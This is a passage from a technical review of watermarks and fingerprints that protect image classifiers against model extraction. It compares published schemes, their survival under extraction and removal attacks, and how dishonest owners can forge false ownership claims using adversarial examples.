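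The best evidence that the simulated theft helps is a test in which Mei and colleagues used the same trigger sets with and without it. With the default trigger set on CIFAR-10, the simulation raised the success rate in soft-label copies from 3.73% to 99.87%. The rate rose from 31.30% to 99.73% for trigger images that blend two classes, much as MEA-Defender's do, and from 52.33% to 94.47% for out-of-distribution images. The kind of trigger therefore mattered much less once the owner had trained against a copy.

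T2S appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 90.05% without a mark and 89.54% with one based on trucks and frogs. Across all pairs of classes, however, the marked models averaged 88.34%, a loss of about 1.7 points. The mark's success rate in copies averaged 99.27% over the same pairs and was lowest, at 78%, when the pattern came from cats and the target was "dog".

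### Why hard labels carry less of a mark

Lv and colleagues acknowledge that MEA-Defender does not survive extraction with hard labels. They explain that their mark works by shifting the decision boundary, and that soft labels contain more information about where the boundary lies. Suppose a mark changes the output for a photograph of a truck from 90% "truck" and 2% "frog" to 85% and 7%. The hard label is still "truck", and it would change only for images very close to the boundary.

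*DeepTracer* measured the same effect for several designs, using Knockoff, an extraction attack that queries the source model with real images. The table shows watermark success rates in percent.

| Mark | CIFAR-10, unmarked model | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 0.91 | 13.02 | 4.67 | 27.60 | 1.04 |
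| Margin-based | 10.24 | 21.76 | 18.08 | 5.12 | 1.28 |
| MEA-Defender | 2.01 | 92.15 | 36.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four-class mark | 0.00 | 98.75 | 74.70 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

MEA-Defender kept more of its mark with hard labels on CIFAR-10 than its designers' account suggests, enough to pass their 30% threshold. The zeros on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret because those copies were only about 22% and 25% accurate, roughly half as accurate as the source model. A copy that has hardly learned the task may not have learned the features the mark depends on. The four-class mark survived in copies that were not much more accurate, though that mark's designers also ran the comparison.

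The results for margin-based marking are much worse than those of Kim and colleagues, who reported 51.33% with hard labels on CIFAR-10 and 40.00% on CIFAR-100. Part of the difference may come from the trigger sets. An unmarked classifier with 82% accuracy that spread its errors evenly would match only about 2% of random wrong labels on ordinary photographs, not 10.24%. The two tests also used different attackers and, on CIFAR-10, different networks.

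Some of T2S's watermark must reach the copies through hard labels. An unmarked CIFAR-10 model, trained on correct labels, gave the target label to 0.32% of the trigger set, while copies trained on the source model's hard labels gave it to 97.56%. The hard labels differ from the correct ones only where the source model makes a mistake, so the copies probably learn the watermark from these mistakes.

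Lv and colleagues justify assuming that attackers use soft labels by arguing that hard labels generally produce worse copies. But an attacker who receives soft labels can keep only the top class, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. When Mei and colleagues did this to an EWE model on CIFAR-10, the copy was 3.6 percentage points less accurate and carried almost no watermark. Kim and colleagues found that their hard-label copies were slightly more accurate than their soft-label ones. The argument is stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where hard labels lowered the accuracy of an EWE model's copy by more than 12 points.

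### Attackers unlike the simulated one

T2S's stand-in copy has the same architecture as the source model, trains on the owner's images and receives soft labels. The main attacker in the tests matches it in all three respects. Mei and colleagues call this the worst case for the owner because the attacker knows so much. Such an attacker can make the most accurate copy, but the owner has tuned the mark against exactly this attack. To check whether the mark survives other attacks, Mei and colleagues also ran tests with hard labels, different architectures and different queries.

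| Change from the main CIFAR-10 test | Copy accuracy (%) | Watermark success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.87 | 99.87 |
| Copy is a wide residual network | 88.96 | 99.96 |
| Copy is a small vision transformer | 70.81 | 80.53 |
| Copy is MobileViT, part convolutional and part transformer | 83.04 | 85.20 |
| Queries from CIFAR-100 | 82.30 | 99.76 |
| Queries from STL-10 | 87.78 | 100.00 |
| Queries from Tiny-ImageNet | 87.49 | 100.00 |

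A transformer compares all parts of an image with one another, instead of applying small filters across it. The mark was weaker in the transformer copies but far from lost, even though the stand-in copy had been a residual network. Querying with images from other collections did not weaken the mark. Mei and colleagues suggest that learning the ordinary task from the owner's images partly offsets the mark, and that this does not happen with images the source model has never seen.

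A second extraction, in which an attacker copies the copy, also failed to remove T2S's watermark, though it had nearly erased DAWN's false answers. On CIFAR-10, the watermark's success rate in these second copies was 99.93% or 100%, depending on the queries. Unlike DAWN, T2S changes how the model itself behaves, and a copy that inherits this behaviour can pass it on.

Adding correct labels to the copy's training data weakened the watermarks more. Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, on both the marked model's soft labels and the correct ones, as an owner might do to compress a model before releasing it. The watermark's success rate was 73.87% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 18.85 points, and 80.67% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the drop to the correct labels, though the change of architecture may also have contributed. Kim and colleagues kept the same architecture and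 added correct labels to a soft-label extraction. The success rate of their own watermark fell from 82.00% to 72.67%, while EWE's fell from 51.01% to 1.64%. A thief rarely has correct labels for every query, and one who does has less need to copy the source model.

These tests of T2S mostly change one condition at a time. An attacker could combine hard labels with a transformer and outside images, or start from a pretrained network, the attack that removed EWE on both datasets Lukas and colleagues tested. T2S's results against the simpler attacks do not show how well it would withstand these.

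The comparison also omits an important rival, MEA-Defender, because Mei and colleagues could not establish a reliable baseline for it. They report that the published code gave lower success rates than most of those in the original paper, and that the paper's results varied under identical conditions, from 84.40% to 71.05% on CIFAR-10. Those two figures come from different networks, the first from one resembling VGG and the second from ResNet-18. But the results for the VGG-like network also vary, from 84.40% in one test to 76.20% in another. *DeepTracer*'s rate of 92.15% shows that another group could obtain a strong watermark on CIFAR-10, at least with a VGG-like network and soft labels. Mei and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for which Lv and colleagues had also reported lower rates.

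## Removal after extraction and the class-level watermark

A thief who has extracted a model can alter the copy's parameters before offering it to anyone. A watermark that survives extraction may therefore also have to survive a removal attack. Xiao, Ye and colleagues studied extraction followed by removal in *Class-feature Watermark* (2025). On CIFAR-10, their attacker tries to remove the watermark from the copy using labelled task images amounting to 5% of the training set.

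They argue that earlier tests gave owners false confidence. Most removal methods target ordinary backdoors, and entanglement weakens these methods. An entangled watermark that survives them might still be removed by an attack designed for it.

### Measuring entanglement by the weakest layer

EWE raises entanglement through the soft nearest neighbour loss, but Xiao and colleagues wanted a single number that would apply to any behavioural mark. At each layer, they average the representations of the trigger-set inputs, average those of ordinary inputs, and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The entanglement is the smallest of these cosines, ignoring sign:

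entanglement = min over layers l of |mₗ · nₗ| / (‖mₗ‖ ‖nₗ‖)

Here mₗ is the average for the trigger set at layer l and nₗ the average for ordinary inputs. A network with cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at three layers has an entanglement of 0.2, the smallest of the three. They use the minimum because they expect extraction to lose the mark if the two averages are perpendicular at any one layer.

Two groups of inputs can have the same average representation even when their individual representations differ. Suppose two trigger-set inputs have representations (2, 0) and (0, 2), while every ordinary input is at (1, 1). Both groups average to (1, 1), so the cosine between the averages is 1, although each trigger-set input is 45 degrees away from the ordinary ones.

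Xiao and colleagues compared the entanglement measure with the success rates of several watermarks and backdoors in extracted copies. Success rates rose with entanglement and dropped sharply when it was below 0.3. The type of trigger mattered less, and even a simple stamped patch carried over well when its entanglement was high enough.

### What extraction cannot recover

The first theorem in *Class-feature Watermark* concerns a linear model, which multiplies its input by a matrix to produce an output. An attacker sends queries, collects the outputs and fits a new matrix to them by least squares. Every output of the copy is then a weighted sum of the collected outputs. If the source model's output for some input is nonzero and perpendicular to all the collected outputs, the copy cannot reproduce it. For example, if the queries return (1, 0) and (3, 0), the copy cannot output (0, 1).

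This condition rarely holds for a watermark, because the owner's chosen label is usually one of the task's own classes. If the label is "frog", ordinary pictures of frogs produce much the same output as the trigger set does. Xiao and colleagues extend the conclusion from outputs to representations, which is closer to what happens in practice. For a linear model, a short calculation supports the extension. The fitted matrix has the form

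θ̂ = Σᵢ cᵢ xᵢᵀ

where the xᵢ are the attacker's queries and each cᵢ is a list of coefficients, one per output. The copy's output for a new input x is therefore Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ · x). If x is perpendicular to every query, all the dot products are zero, and the copy has no preference for any class.

The hyperdimensional classifiers that Poursiami and colleagues tested come close to this case, and all their extracted copies lost the mark.

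The result depends on the fitting method. Least squares picks the smallest matrix that fits the queries, but many other matrices also fit them and give different outputs for perpendicular inputs, like the networks with different values of c in the two-input example. So the queries contain no information about the mark, but a copy could still have it by coincidence. In a deep network, the copy also learns its own representations, and two inputs that are perpendicular in the source model need not be perpendicular in the copy. The evidence that more entanglement makes a mark transfer better comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

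### Entanglement and resistance to removal

The second theorem links entanglement to removal. For an input x, let g(x) be the list of derivatives of the network's output with respect to each of its parameters. The dot product g(x) · g(x′) measures how much a small training step on x changes the output for x′. If these products are close to zero when x is a trigger-set input and x′ is an ordinary one, an attacker can change the network's answers to the trigger set without affecting its answers to ordinary inputs. If they are large, changing the trigger-set answers also changes the ordinary ones.

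Xiao and colleagues state that the overall size of these products, for N_w trigger-set inputs and N ordinary ones, satisfies

overlap ≥ N_w × N × entanglement

Earlier work found a correlation between entanglement and resistance to known removal methods, so more entanglement should make a watermark harder to remove.

The proof assumes a fully connected network with a single output. ResNet-18 has convolutional layers, skip connections and, on CIFAR-10, ten outputs. The bound can also fail in a very simple network, such as one with a single weight θ and output θx, when the only trigger-set input and the only ordinary input both equal 0.1. The two inputs point in the same direction, so the entanglement is 1 and the bound requires an overlap of at least 1. But the derivative of the output with respect to θ is 0.1 for each input, so the overlap is 0.01. The proof wrongly replaces products of representations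 with cosines, which ignore the representations' lengths.

A corrected version would need a condition on those lengths, and another to stop the contributions of different layers from cancelling. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a connection between entanglement and resistance, but it doesn't guarantee one. Even a correct bound wouldn't show how well a watermark resists new removal methods, because the correlation with resistance comes from experiments on existing ones.

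### Eight removal methods and a ninth

Xiao and colleagues tested EWE, MEA-Defender, margin-based marking and a blended mark, which is an ordinary backdoor whose trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into the whole image. They put each mark in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and extracted the model with 25,000 queries. They then tried eight earlier removal methods and one of their own.

All four marks consist of individual task inputs that the owner has altered or relabelled, and their new attack exploits this. The table gives watermark success rates in percent. The copies come from one of two extraction attacks, and the other gave similar results.

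| Mark | Unmarked model | Source model | Source model after the new attack | Copy | Copy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.53 | 99.88 | 8.75 | 99.65 | 5.88 |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96 | 96.50 | 7.64 | 99.20 | 4.76 |
| Margin-based | 10.00 | 100.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| Blended | 1.53 | 99.85 | 9.80 | 42.96 | 2.81 |

Almost all of EWE's mark reached the copies here, whereas Mei and colleagues measured 15% with soft labels and 0.6% with hard ones. The queries may explain much of the difference, because Mei and colleagues' attacker used the owner's training images, while this one had few task images and added many from ImageNet. Copies have often picked up more of a mark when the queries included images from outside the task. The trigger sets probably differed too, since unmarked models gave EWE's target label 17.53% of the time here but never in Mei and colleagues'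 CIFAR-10 test.

Margin-based marking did much worse than in Kim and colleagues' own tests. It used only ten trigger inputs, so a 10% rate means one match. The marked source model was 73.77% accurate, compared with 93.55% for an unmarked one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy mainly to the method's incompatibility with data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly shifted or flipped images.

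None of the eight earlier methods removed every mark from the source models. The new attack reduced EWE's success rate by 91.25%, to 8.75%, and lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it cut EWE's success rate in a ResNet-50 from 99.95% to 10.55% and lowered accuracy by about two points. The best earlier method cut the success rate to 69.14%.

These headline figures apply to a thief who has stolen the source model's parameters. In the extracted CIFAR-10 copies, three of the earlier methods also reduced EWE's success rate to 5.31%, 10.21% and 10.23%, below the unmarked rate of 17.53%. One of the three lowered accuracy by only 0.58 points, slightly less than the new attack's 0.64. Existing methods could therefore already remove EWE after extraction, the case Xiao and colleagues set out to examine. Their comparison did not include *MarkErase*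 (2025), which had appeared five months earlier. It describes another attack on entangled watermarks and reports that the attack brings the watermark's success rate close to zero with minimal loss of accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues say that their attack brings every mark below the rate in unmarked models, but their CIFAR-10 results support this only for EWE and margin-based marking. MEA-Defender's mark fell to 7.64% in the source model, while unmarked models gave its label 0.96% of the time. With 1,000 trigger inputs, the source model would produce about 76 matches and an unmarked model about ten. The source model would be judged innocent under MEA-Defender's 30% threshold, though an owner who had measured the unmarked rate might still notice the difference. To use that difference as evidence, the owner would also have to show that the attack doesn't raise the rate in models that never had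 the mark.

### A class made of outside images

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose using images from outside the task instead of altered task inputs. The owner collects several kinds of these images and gives them all the same label, as though they formed a class. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with the task. The invented class has no output of its own, so the images take the label of an existing class.

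Unlike IBM's unrelated images, these images are varied, so an independent model should assign them to many classes. The owner can check this with a pretrained model when choosing them. Images too unrelated to the task cause more false alarms, so Xiao and colleagues also require the two collections to be similar enough before the owner may claim a match.

The owner first trains the network on the task and the invented class together, then fine-tunes it with two extra loss terms. One term, which replaces the soft nearest neighbour loss, increases the cosine similarity between the average representations of the outside images and the task images, summed over the later layers.

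The other term keeps the representations of the outside images close together. Extraction can distort these representations unevenly and scatter them, so the term penalises differences between them along the directions in which the task's own representations vary most. Xiao and colleagues derived these directions from a linear approximation of the copy. They compared the main directions before and after extraction or removal, and in most settings over 80% of the cosines between them exceeded 0.6.

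Keeping the images together also gives the owner a second way to recognise a copy. In one test, removal cut the share of images given the owner's chosen label from 100% to 19.60%, but their representations still formed a tight cluster, and many of the images had moved together to another class. Xiao and colleagues therefore add the share given this second label to the share given the chosen label.

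Counting either of two labels as a match doubles the match rate expected by chance, from 10% to 20% if a model chooses evenly among ten classes. The chance rate would rise further if the owner could pick the second label after seeing the suspect model's answers. Xiao and colleagues found that the second label is usually the class whose main direction of variation is most nearly opposite to that of the chosen class. An owner could use this rule to predict the second label and commit to it in advance.

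### How well the new mark survived

The tests covered images, text (DBPedia) and speech. CIFAR-20 contains the CIFAR-100 images grouped into 20 broader classes. The table shows the percentage of the invented class that received either label, except in the last column, which counts only the owner's original label. Ranges span the results from the two extraction attacks.

| Task | Accuracy lost by marking (points) | Unmarked model | Copy | Copy after removal | Copy after removal, original label only |
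|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 12.00 | 88.00–94.00 | 74.67–79.33 | 65.60 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.35 | 6.67 | 81.33–85.33 | 64.67–70.67 | 56.00 |
| Imagenette | 2.70 | 11.35 | 83.33–86.67 | 73.33–76.67 | 61.33 |
| DBPedia | 0.14 | 15.39 | 94.32–97.33 | 80.64–88.72 | 73.45 |
| Speech Commands | 0.34 | 8.66 | 94.00–95.00 | 79.35–82.12 | 70.12 |

Xiao and colleagues report that at least 70.15% of the mark survives extraction and removal together, but one of their CIFAR-20 copies scored 64.67%. The lower score makes little practical difference, because that copy still produced 97 matches on 150 images, compared with ten for an unmarked model. The images came from only four ImageNet classes, so an independent model could accidentally give the owner's label to most of one class (about a quarter of the set), but that would still produce far fewer than 97 matches.

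The second label does not explain the class-level watermark's advantage over earlier watermarks. When Xiao and colleagues also counted two labels for EWE, its watermark success rate in extracted copies was only 22.34% after removal.

Marking lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points on four of the five tasks. On Imagenette, it lowered accuracy by 2.70 points, compared with 1.70 for EWE. Xiao and colleagues suggest that entangling outside images does more harm at higher image resolutions.

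They also trained CIFAR-10 models with different combinations of the extra terms, which provides a test of their entanglement measure.

| Extra terms | Entanglement | Source accuracy (%) | Original label in copy (%) | Either label in copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70 | 57.33 | 70.00 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13 | 73.33 | 77.33 |
| Cosine term | 0.92 | 93.31 | 92.00 | 94.00 |
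| Clustering term | 0.04 | 93.40 | 68.67 | 84.00 |
| Cosine and clustering terms | 0.75 | 93.26 | 91.33 | 94.00 |

The cosine term raised the success rate in copies and reduced accuracy much less than the soft nearest neighbour loss did. But the entanglement measure does not reliably predict whether a mark will survive extraction. The model with an entanglement of 0.04 passed on more of its mark than the one with 0.19, and the model with 0.75 passed on more than the one with 0.85. The clustering term alone produced a success rate of 68.67%, so near-perpendicular representations at one layer are not enough to block a mark. The ImageNet images among the attacker's queries may again explain why the mark survived, since they could resemble the invented class more closely than the task's own images do. An attacker with enough task images to avoid using ImageNet might end up with a weaker mark.

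### The missing attack

The new removal attack succeeds against marks made from individual task inputs. The class-feature watermark contains no such inputs and it survived the attack, which shows that the redesign fixed the weakness it was meant to fix. Xiao and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew the new scheme and designed an attack for it.

They tried the eight earlier methods and ordinary adversarial training, but none reduced the combined rate for the two labels below 72.67% in CIFAR-10 copies. They also considered an attacker who plants a rival mark with the same label or a different one. The owner's mark still scored at least 92.70% in copies, while the rival marks reached at most 62.50%.

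Another experiment tested whether the thief could recognise the owner's queries. The better of two anomaly detectors scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither detector was designed to find a tight cluster of outside images, which a method that searches for isolated points can miss because the images are so close together.

In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker may not need a separate removal step. They built copies on features learned from unrelated, unlabelled images, much as in transfer learning, and trained them with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the mark's success rate in the copies was 5.50% for EWE, 2.33% for MEA-Defender and 5.39% for margin-based marking. All three copies were more accurate than their source models. EWE's mark was already weak in the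 source model, at 26.88%, but the other two were fully embedded. Luan and colleagues did not test the class-feature watermark.

Mei and colleagues did not test it either, though they tried to remove T2S's mark from finished copies. Storing the weights at 4-bit precision left the mark's success rate above 95%, and it stayed above 90% until they had deleted more than 70% of the weights, by which point the copies had lost much of their accuracy. These are general compression methods, not attacks on entangled marks. T2S's resistance to Xiao and colleagues' attack is therefore unknown, and its default trigger set consists of task images with an added pattern, the kind of mark that attack exploits.

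A different response is to do without trigger inputs. Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, write a secret message into averages of the model's outputs for ordinary inputs. One version uses the class scores and another uses the representations, for services that return those to customers. In ten CIFAR-100 runs, they detected each mark in every copy trained to imitate the marked output, and marking lowered the source model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

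Removal attacks could strip the mark in the class scores, but the copies lost accuracy. Unmarked models also lost accuracy under the same attacks, so the loss came from the attacks and not from any entanglement between the mark and the task. An attacker can evade the test for the mark in the representations by rotating all of them, which doesn't harm the model. The method also requires full soft labels or representations, and Karim and colleagues make no claims about hard labels or attempts to overwrite the mark.

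## False ownership claims against independent models

A dishonest model owner can accuse a competitor who copied nothing. Liu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024) showed that such an owner can prepare a trigger set that will match models other people train later. They surveyed 16 watermarks and fingerprints that rely on a trigger set, including EWE, and argued that all of them are vulnerable to such claims.

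### How a judge decides

The accuser gives the judge a source model, a trigger set and a commitment to both. The commitment also names the accuser and carries a timestamp. The judge then makes four checks:

1. The source model gives the claimed labels to enough of the trigger-set inputs, and those labels are wrong.
2. The suspect model does the same.
3. The commitment opens to the model and trigger set that the accuser has presented.
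4. The commitment is older than any that the holder of the suspect model has made.

The timestamp settles disputes over two marks in one model. A thief can't train a second mark into a model before it exists, so an owner who commits to a mark before releasing the model has the earlier timestamp. The same check defeats a forger who only searches a finished model for unusual answers to pass off as a mark.

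Without a timestamp showing when a key was chosen, a false claimant can easily search for one that matches someone else's model. *MeMark* (2026) describes a test on a spiking neural network, a kind of network whose units communicate in pulses. A key chosen without looking at the model matched 16 of 32 bits in its outputs, no better than guessing, while a key chosen after inspecting the model matched all 32, although nobody had changed the model. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped commitment, so most developers would have no protection against such a claim.

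A timestamp doesn't protect against a false claim prepared in advance. If an accuser registers a trigger set in January and a competitor releases an independently trained model in June, the accuser has the earlier date. The accuser then needs only a trigger set whose labels the June model will happen to predict.

A claimant can get such a match by registering many trigger sets and waiting, a risk that *MeMark* also notes. If an unrelated model has a 5% chance of matching any one set, and the matches are independent, it has a 64% chance of matching at least one of 20. A judge can counter this by limiting the number of sets or requiring stronger evidence from each. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends fixing in advance the rule for combining several keys and controlling their joint error rate.

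### Adversarial examples as a trigger set

A more reliable way is to use adversarial examples. The accuser can alter some photographs until the accuser's own model misclassifies them, then register them with the resulting wrong labels. The accuser can expect many later models to make the same mistakes, because models for the same task learn similar features, and an example that misleads one will often mislead others.

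The source model in such a claim needs no watermark. It passes the judge's first check because it already misclassifies the altered photographs. The check also requires the labels to be wrong, and they are, because a person looking at the altered photograph of a deer still sees a deer.

An honest owner who uses the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues rejects any that mislead independent models, but a dishonest owner skips this step, and a judge who sees only the finished images may not notice. EWE has a similar weakness, because a dishonest owner can reverse its optional pixel adjustment to make unmarked models more likely to predict the target label. Altered pixels don't prove cheating, since honest owners may alter them too.

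Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect's training data, which is realistic for everyday photographs but less so for rare or private data. The accuser doesn't need access to the suspect model or knowledge of its architecture. *SWAP* (2025) describes the same threat for soft prompts, which are small learned inputs that adapt the image model CLIP to a task.

### Where to set the threshold

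How many matches count as proof depends on the decision threshold. The judge has to choose it before any claim arrives and apply it to every claim. To do so, the judge takes the owner's part, marks a model with the scheme in question, and measures the watermark success rate in both copies and independent models. Liu and colleagues compare three rules:

- The lenient threshold is the highest rate among the independent models.
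- The strict threshold is the lowest rate among the copies.
- The middle threshold is the average of the rates for independent models and copies.

The lenient threshold catches nearly every copy but puts innocent developers at risk of false claims, even when the owner is honest. If the judge measures nine independent models and sets the threshold at the highest rate, a tenth model trained the same way has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it, because each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest rate. The strict threshold protects innocent developers better, but a thief can escape detection by weakening the watermark until the stolen model's rate is just below the lowest rate among the judge's copies.

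For EWE on CIFAR-10, the three thresholds were 1.8%, 32.9% and 64.0%. The strict one is high partly because Liu and colleagues made their copies by fine-tuning the source model on its own answers, which they did to make false claims as difficult as possible. A thief with only query access cannot copy a model this way. The CIFAR-10 copies that Jia and colleagues extracted had an average rate of 18.74%, so a judge who used even the middle threshold would not identify a typical one as stolen.

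The lenient threshold would catch those copies, but it would not be safe for other EWE trigger sets. Xiao and colleagues found that unmarked CIFAR-10 models gave EWE's target label 17.53% of the time. A judge using a 1.8% threshold would wrongly identify all of them as copies, even if the owner were honest. Using a single threshold for every claim therefore works poorly when the rate in independent models depends so much on the trigger set.

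### Tests on research models and a commercial service

Liu and colleagues tested false claims against six schemes, using 100 images each time. For CIFAR-10, they split the training images in half. The accuser trained a wide residual network on one half, and the innocent suspect trained a ResNet-34 on the other. For ImageNet, they used ten classes, again with separate data and different architectures. The alterations to the images changed no pixel by more than 16 steps, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, and left the content easy to recognise.

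The other suspect was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. The accuser trained a model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, to label faces as male or female. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for EWE and for the randomly labelled mark of Adi and colleagues.

| Scheme | Task | Lenient threshold (%) | Middle threshold (%) | Strict threshold (%) | Matches in the independent model (%) |
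|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| EWE | ImageNet, ten classes | 12.0 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 87.6 |
| EWE | Faces (Rekognition) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Random labels | CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Random labels | ImageNet, ten classes | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 |
| Random labels | Faces (Rekognition) | 25.7 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |

Every false claim in the table passed even the strict threshold. The narrowest margin was for EWE on CIFAR-10, where the average was 5.3 percentage points above the threshold. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, so some runs may have fallen short. All the images matched when both models had the same architecture, and 78.3% matched when the models had the same training images but different architectures.

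False ownership claims are somewhat harder to make with EWE on CIFAR-10 because all inputs in its trigger set must have the same target label. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, each image can have a different label, so the accuser can register whichever wrong label is easiest to achieve for that image. Choosing labels this way violates their proof's assumption that an unrelated model matches each label only by chance.

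The accuser does not need a more accurate model than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a source model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the middle threshold of all six schemes against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. Preparing the images took less than 20 minutes for each scheme and task, not counting the time to train the models.

Liu and colleagues say that only one scheme withstood false claims at the strict threshold. Its trigger-set inputs are hard to tell from ordinary images, and its strict threshold was 100% because copies matched every label on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But in their results, DAWN also withstood a false claim on CIFAR-10 when both the data and the architecture differed. The claim reached 69.3%, below the strict threshold of 76.0%.

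### The reversed thresholds for faces

EWE's thresholds for faces are reversed, because independent models gave the owner's label to more of the images (3.7%) than copies did (2.0%). The source model had given that label to nearly all of them, but fine-tuning alone erased the watermark. This may be because the entanglement term had a weight of only 0.23 for faces, compared with 64 for CIFAR-10.

No threshold could separate copies from independent models here, so an honest owner could not have proved anything with this mark. Passing a 2.0% threshold also means little. The result for random labels is better evidence against the judge's procedure, because those copies kept much of the mark (59.0%), yet Amazon's service matched more of the labels.

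Rekognition seems to be independent of the accuser's model. Liu and colleagues applied dataset inference to it, without cheating, and found no sign that Amazon had trained it on CelebA. Dataset inference tends to err towards false positives. On CIFAR-10, its similarity measure was 90.0% for independent models and 72.8% for copies, so its thresholds were also reversed.

### What the judge and the suspect can do

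The judge could ask for a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the scheme's procedure. For a watermark, this does not close the main loophole, because the accuser can still choose starting images that are already adversarial. For a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the source model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

Testing the trigger set is more practical. The judge trains several independent models and rejects the claim if they also match the trigger set. In the CIFAR-10 test, independent models matched at most 1.8% of an honest EWE trigger set and 69.3% of a dishonest one, a difference a judge could easily see. The judge could also compare the suspect model with the independent models on the accuser's trigger set, which avoids using a single threshold for all claims.

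This remedy requires data for the task, which a judge may not have. An accuser who can submit claims repeatedly might also learn enough about the judge's models to make images that mislead the suspect model but not the judge's. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The problem is worse if the suspect model has no timestamp, because the accuser can query it first and fit the images to that model alone. The judge's models would then match few of the labels, so the false claim would look genuine.

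The judge could instead generate the trigger set. For a mark like EWE, which depends on the model, the owner would first have to give the judge the model. The owner would also need the judge's help for every model released, although few would lead to a dispute. A fingerprint doesn't change the model, so the judge can wait until somebody makes a claim. *Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (2024) proposes a related arrangement, in which the owner applies to the verifier before marking the model and receives a function for producing evidence in a standard form.

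Developers can also protect themselves through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered the innocent model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Training took between 3 and 30 times as long. The reduced rate of 32.5% is still above the middle threshold of 29.0% for the watermark of Adi and colleagues. The accuser could also make larger alterations, though a judge would notice these more easily.

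It seems unfair to make honest developers accept lower accuracy and use more computing time for this protection. The protection could even harm them in another dispute, because it makes an innocent model more likely to match a Frontier Stitching trigger set.

### A fingerprint with a fixed target

Other researchers have tried to restrict what an accuser can register. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that many fingerprints are easy to abuse because they accept any similarity between two models' outputs. A dishonest owner can alter images to make them unusually easy to classify, and good models will then give nearly the same confident answers. In tests on three fingerprints and two datasets, this made independent models look closer to the source model in all six cases, and in three of them closer than the average model actually derived from it.

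FIT-Print instead requires the outputs to match a target that the owner registers beforehand, such as a logo of 16 by 16 black and white squares. In one version, the owner takes a pair of images for each of the 256 squares, an original and a slightly altered copy. The pair represents 1 if the model's probabilities for the two images are similar enough (a cosine of at least 0.92), and −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the altered images until the source model and several models derived from it reproduce the logo.

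A judge accepts the claim if the suspect model gets no more than 80 of the 256 squares wrong. A model that guessed each square at random would get about 128 wrong, and would get 80 or fewer wrong about once in a billion attempts.

The two versions of FIT-Print identified all 48 derived models in the tests, including eight extracted ones, and flagged none in 144 comparisons with independent models. But in two thirds of those comparisons, one model came from a source trained on flowers and the other from a source trained on dogs. A competitor's classifier for the same task would be a harder test. In another test by Shao and colleagues, a dishonest owner used independent models to prepare the images, and the resulting claims still failed.

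They do not prove that every such claim must fail. The figure of one in a billion assumes that each square is equally likely to be right or wrong for an innocent model, which does not hold when the suspect's service returns only hard labels. In that case, one version's error rate in independent models averaged 36.9%, or about 94 squares. If each square were wrong independently at that rate, an innocent model would pass about 3% of the time, although none did in the experiment.

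### Trigger inputs from a hash chain

*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prevents the owner from choosing the trigger images freely. The owner hashes a secret seed, then hashes the result, and so on. Each result becomes one trigger image, which looks like random noise. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written in a base equal to the number of classes. With ten classes, a signature that begins 4072 gives the first four images the labels 4, 0, 7 and 2.

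A dishonest owner cannot adjust these images to mislead other models, because changing one pixel breaks the chain. Choi and colleagues tested this protection only against marks forged on an existing model, but it should work equally well against claims prepared in advance. An honest owner can also use one mark to settle several disputes by revealing the images in reverse order, because nobody can run the hash function backwards to find the ones still secret.

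An accuser can still try one seed after another. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues calculated that a random seed would give 14 or more matches in 100 with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹², so they treat 14 matches as sufficient proof. This threshold is much too low because their model put 99.62% of random noise images in one class, which makes the number of matches almost exactly the number of times that class appears among the owner's labels. They assume it appears ten times in 100, but about 12% of strings of 100 random digits contain a given digit 14 or more times. An owner with such a signature would nearly always pass the test against an innocent model that puts noise in that class. The judge should therefore calculate the threshold from the owner's registered labels.

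The mark is also a doubtful defence against extraction. It reportedly survived when the attacker trained a new network on the source model's answers, but that test allowed a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, by the same calculation, detecting the mark takes only 12 matches. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transfer learning and distillation defeat the mark.

### A signature checker beside the network

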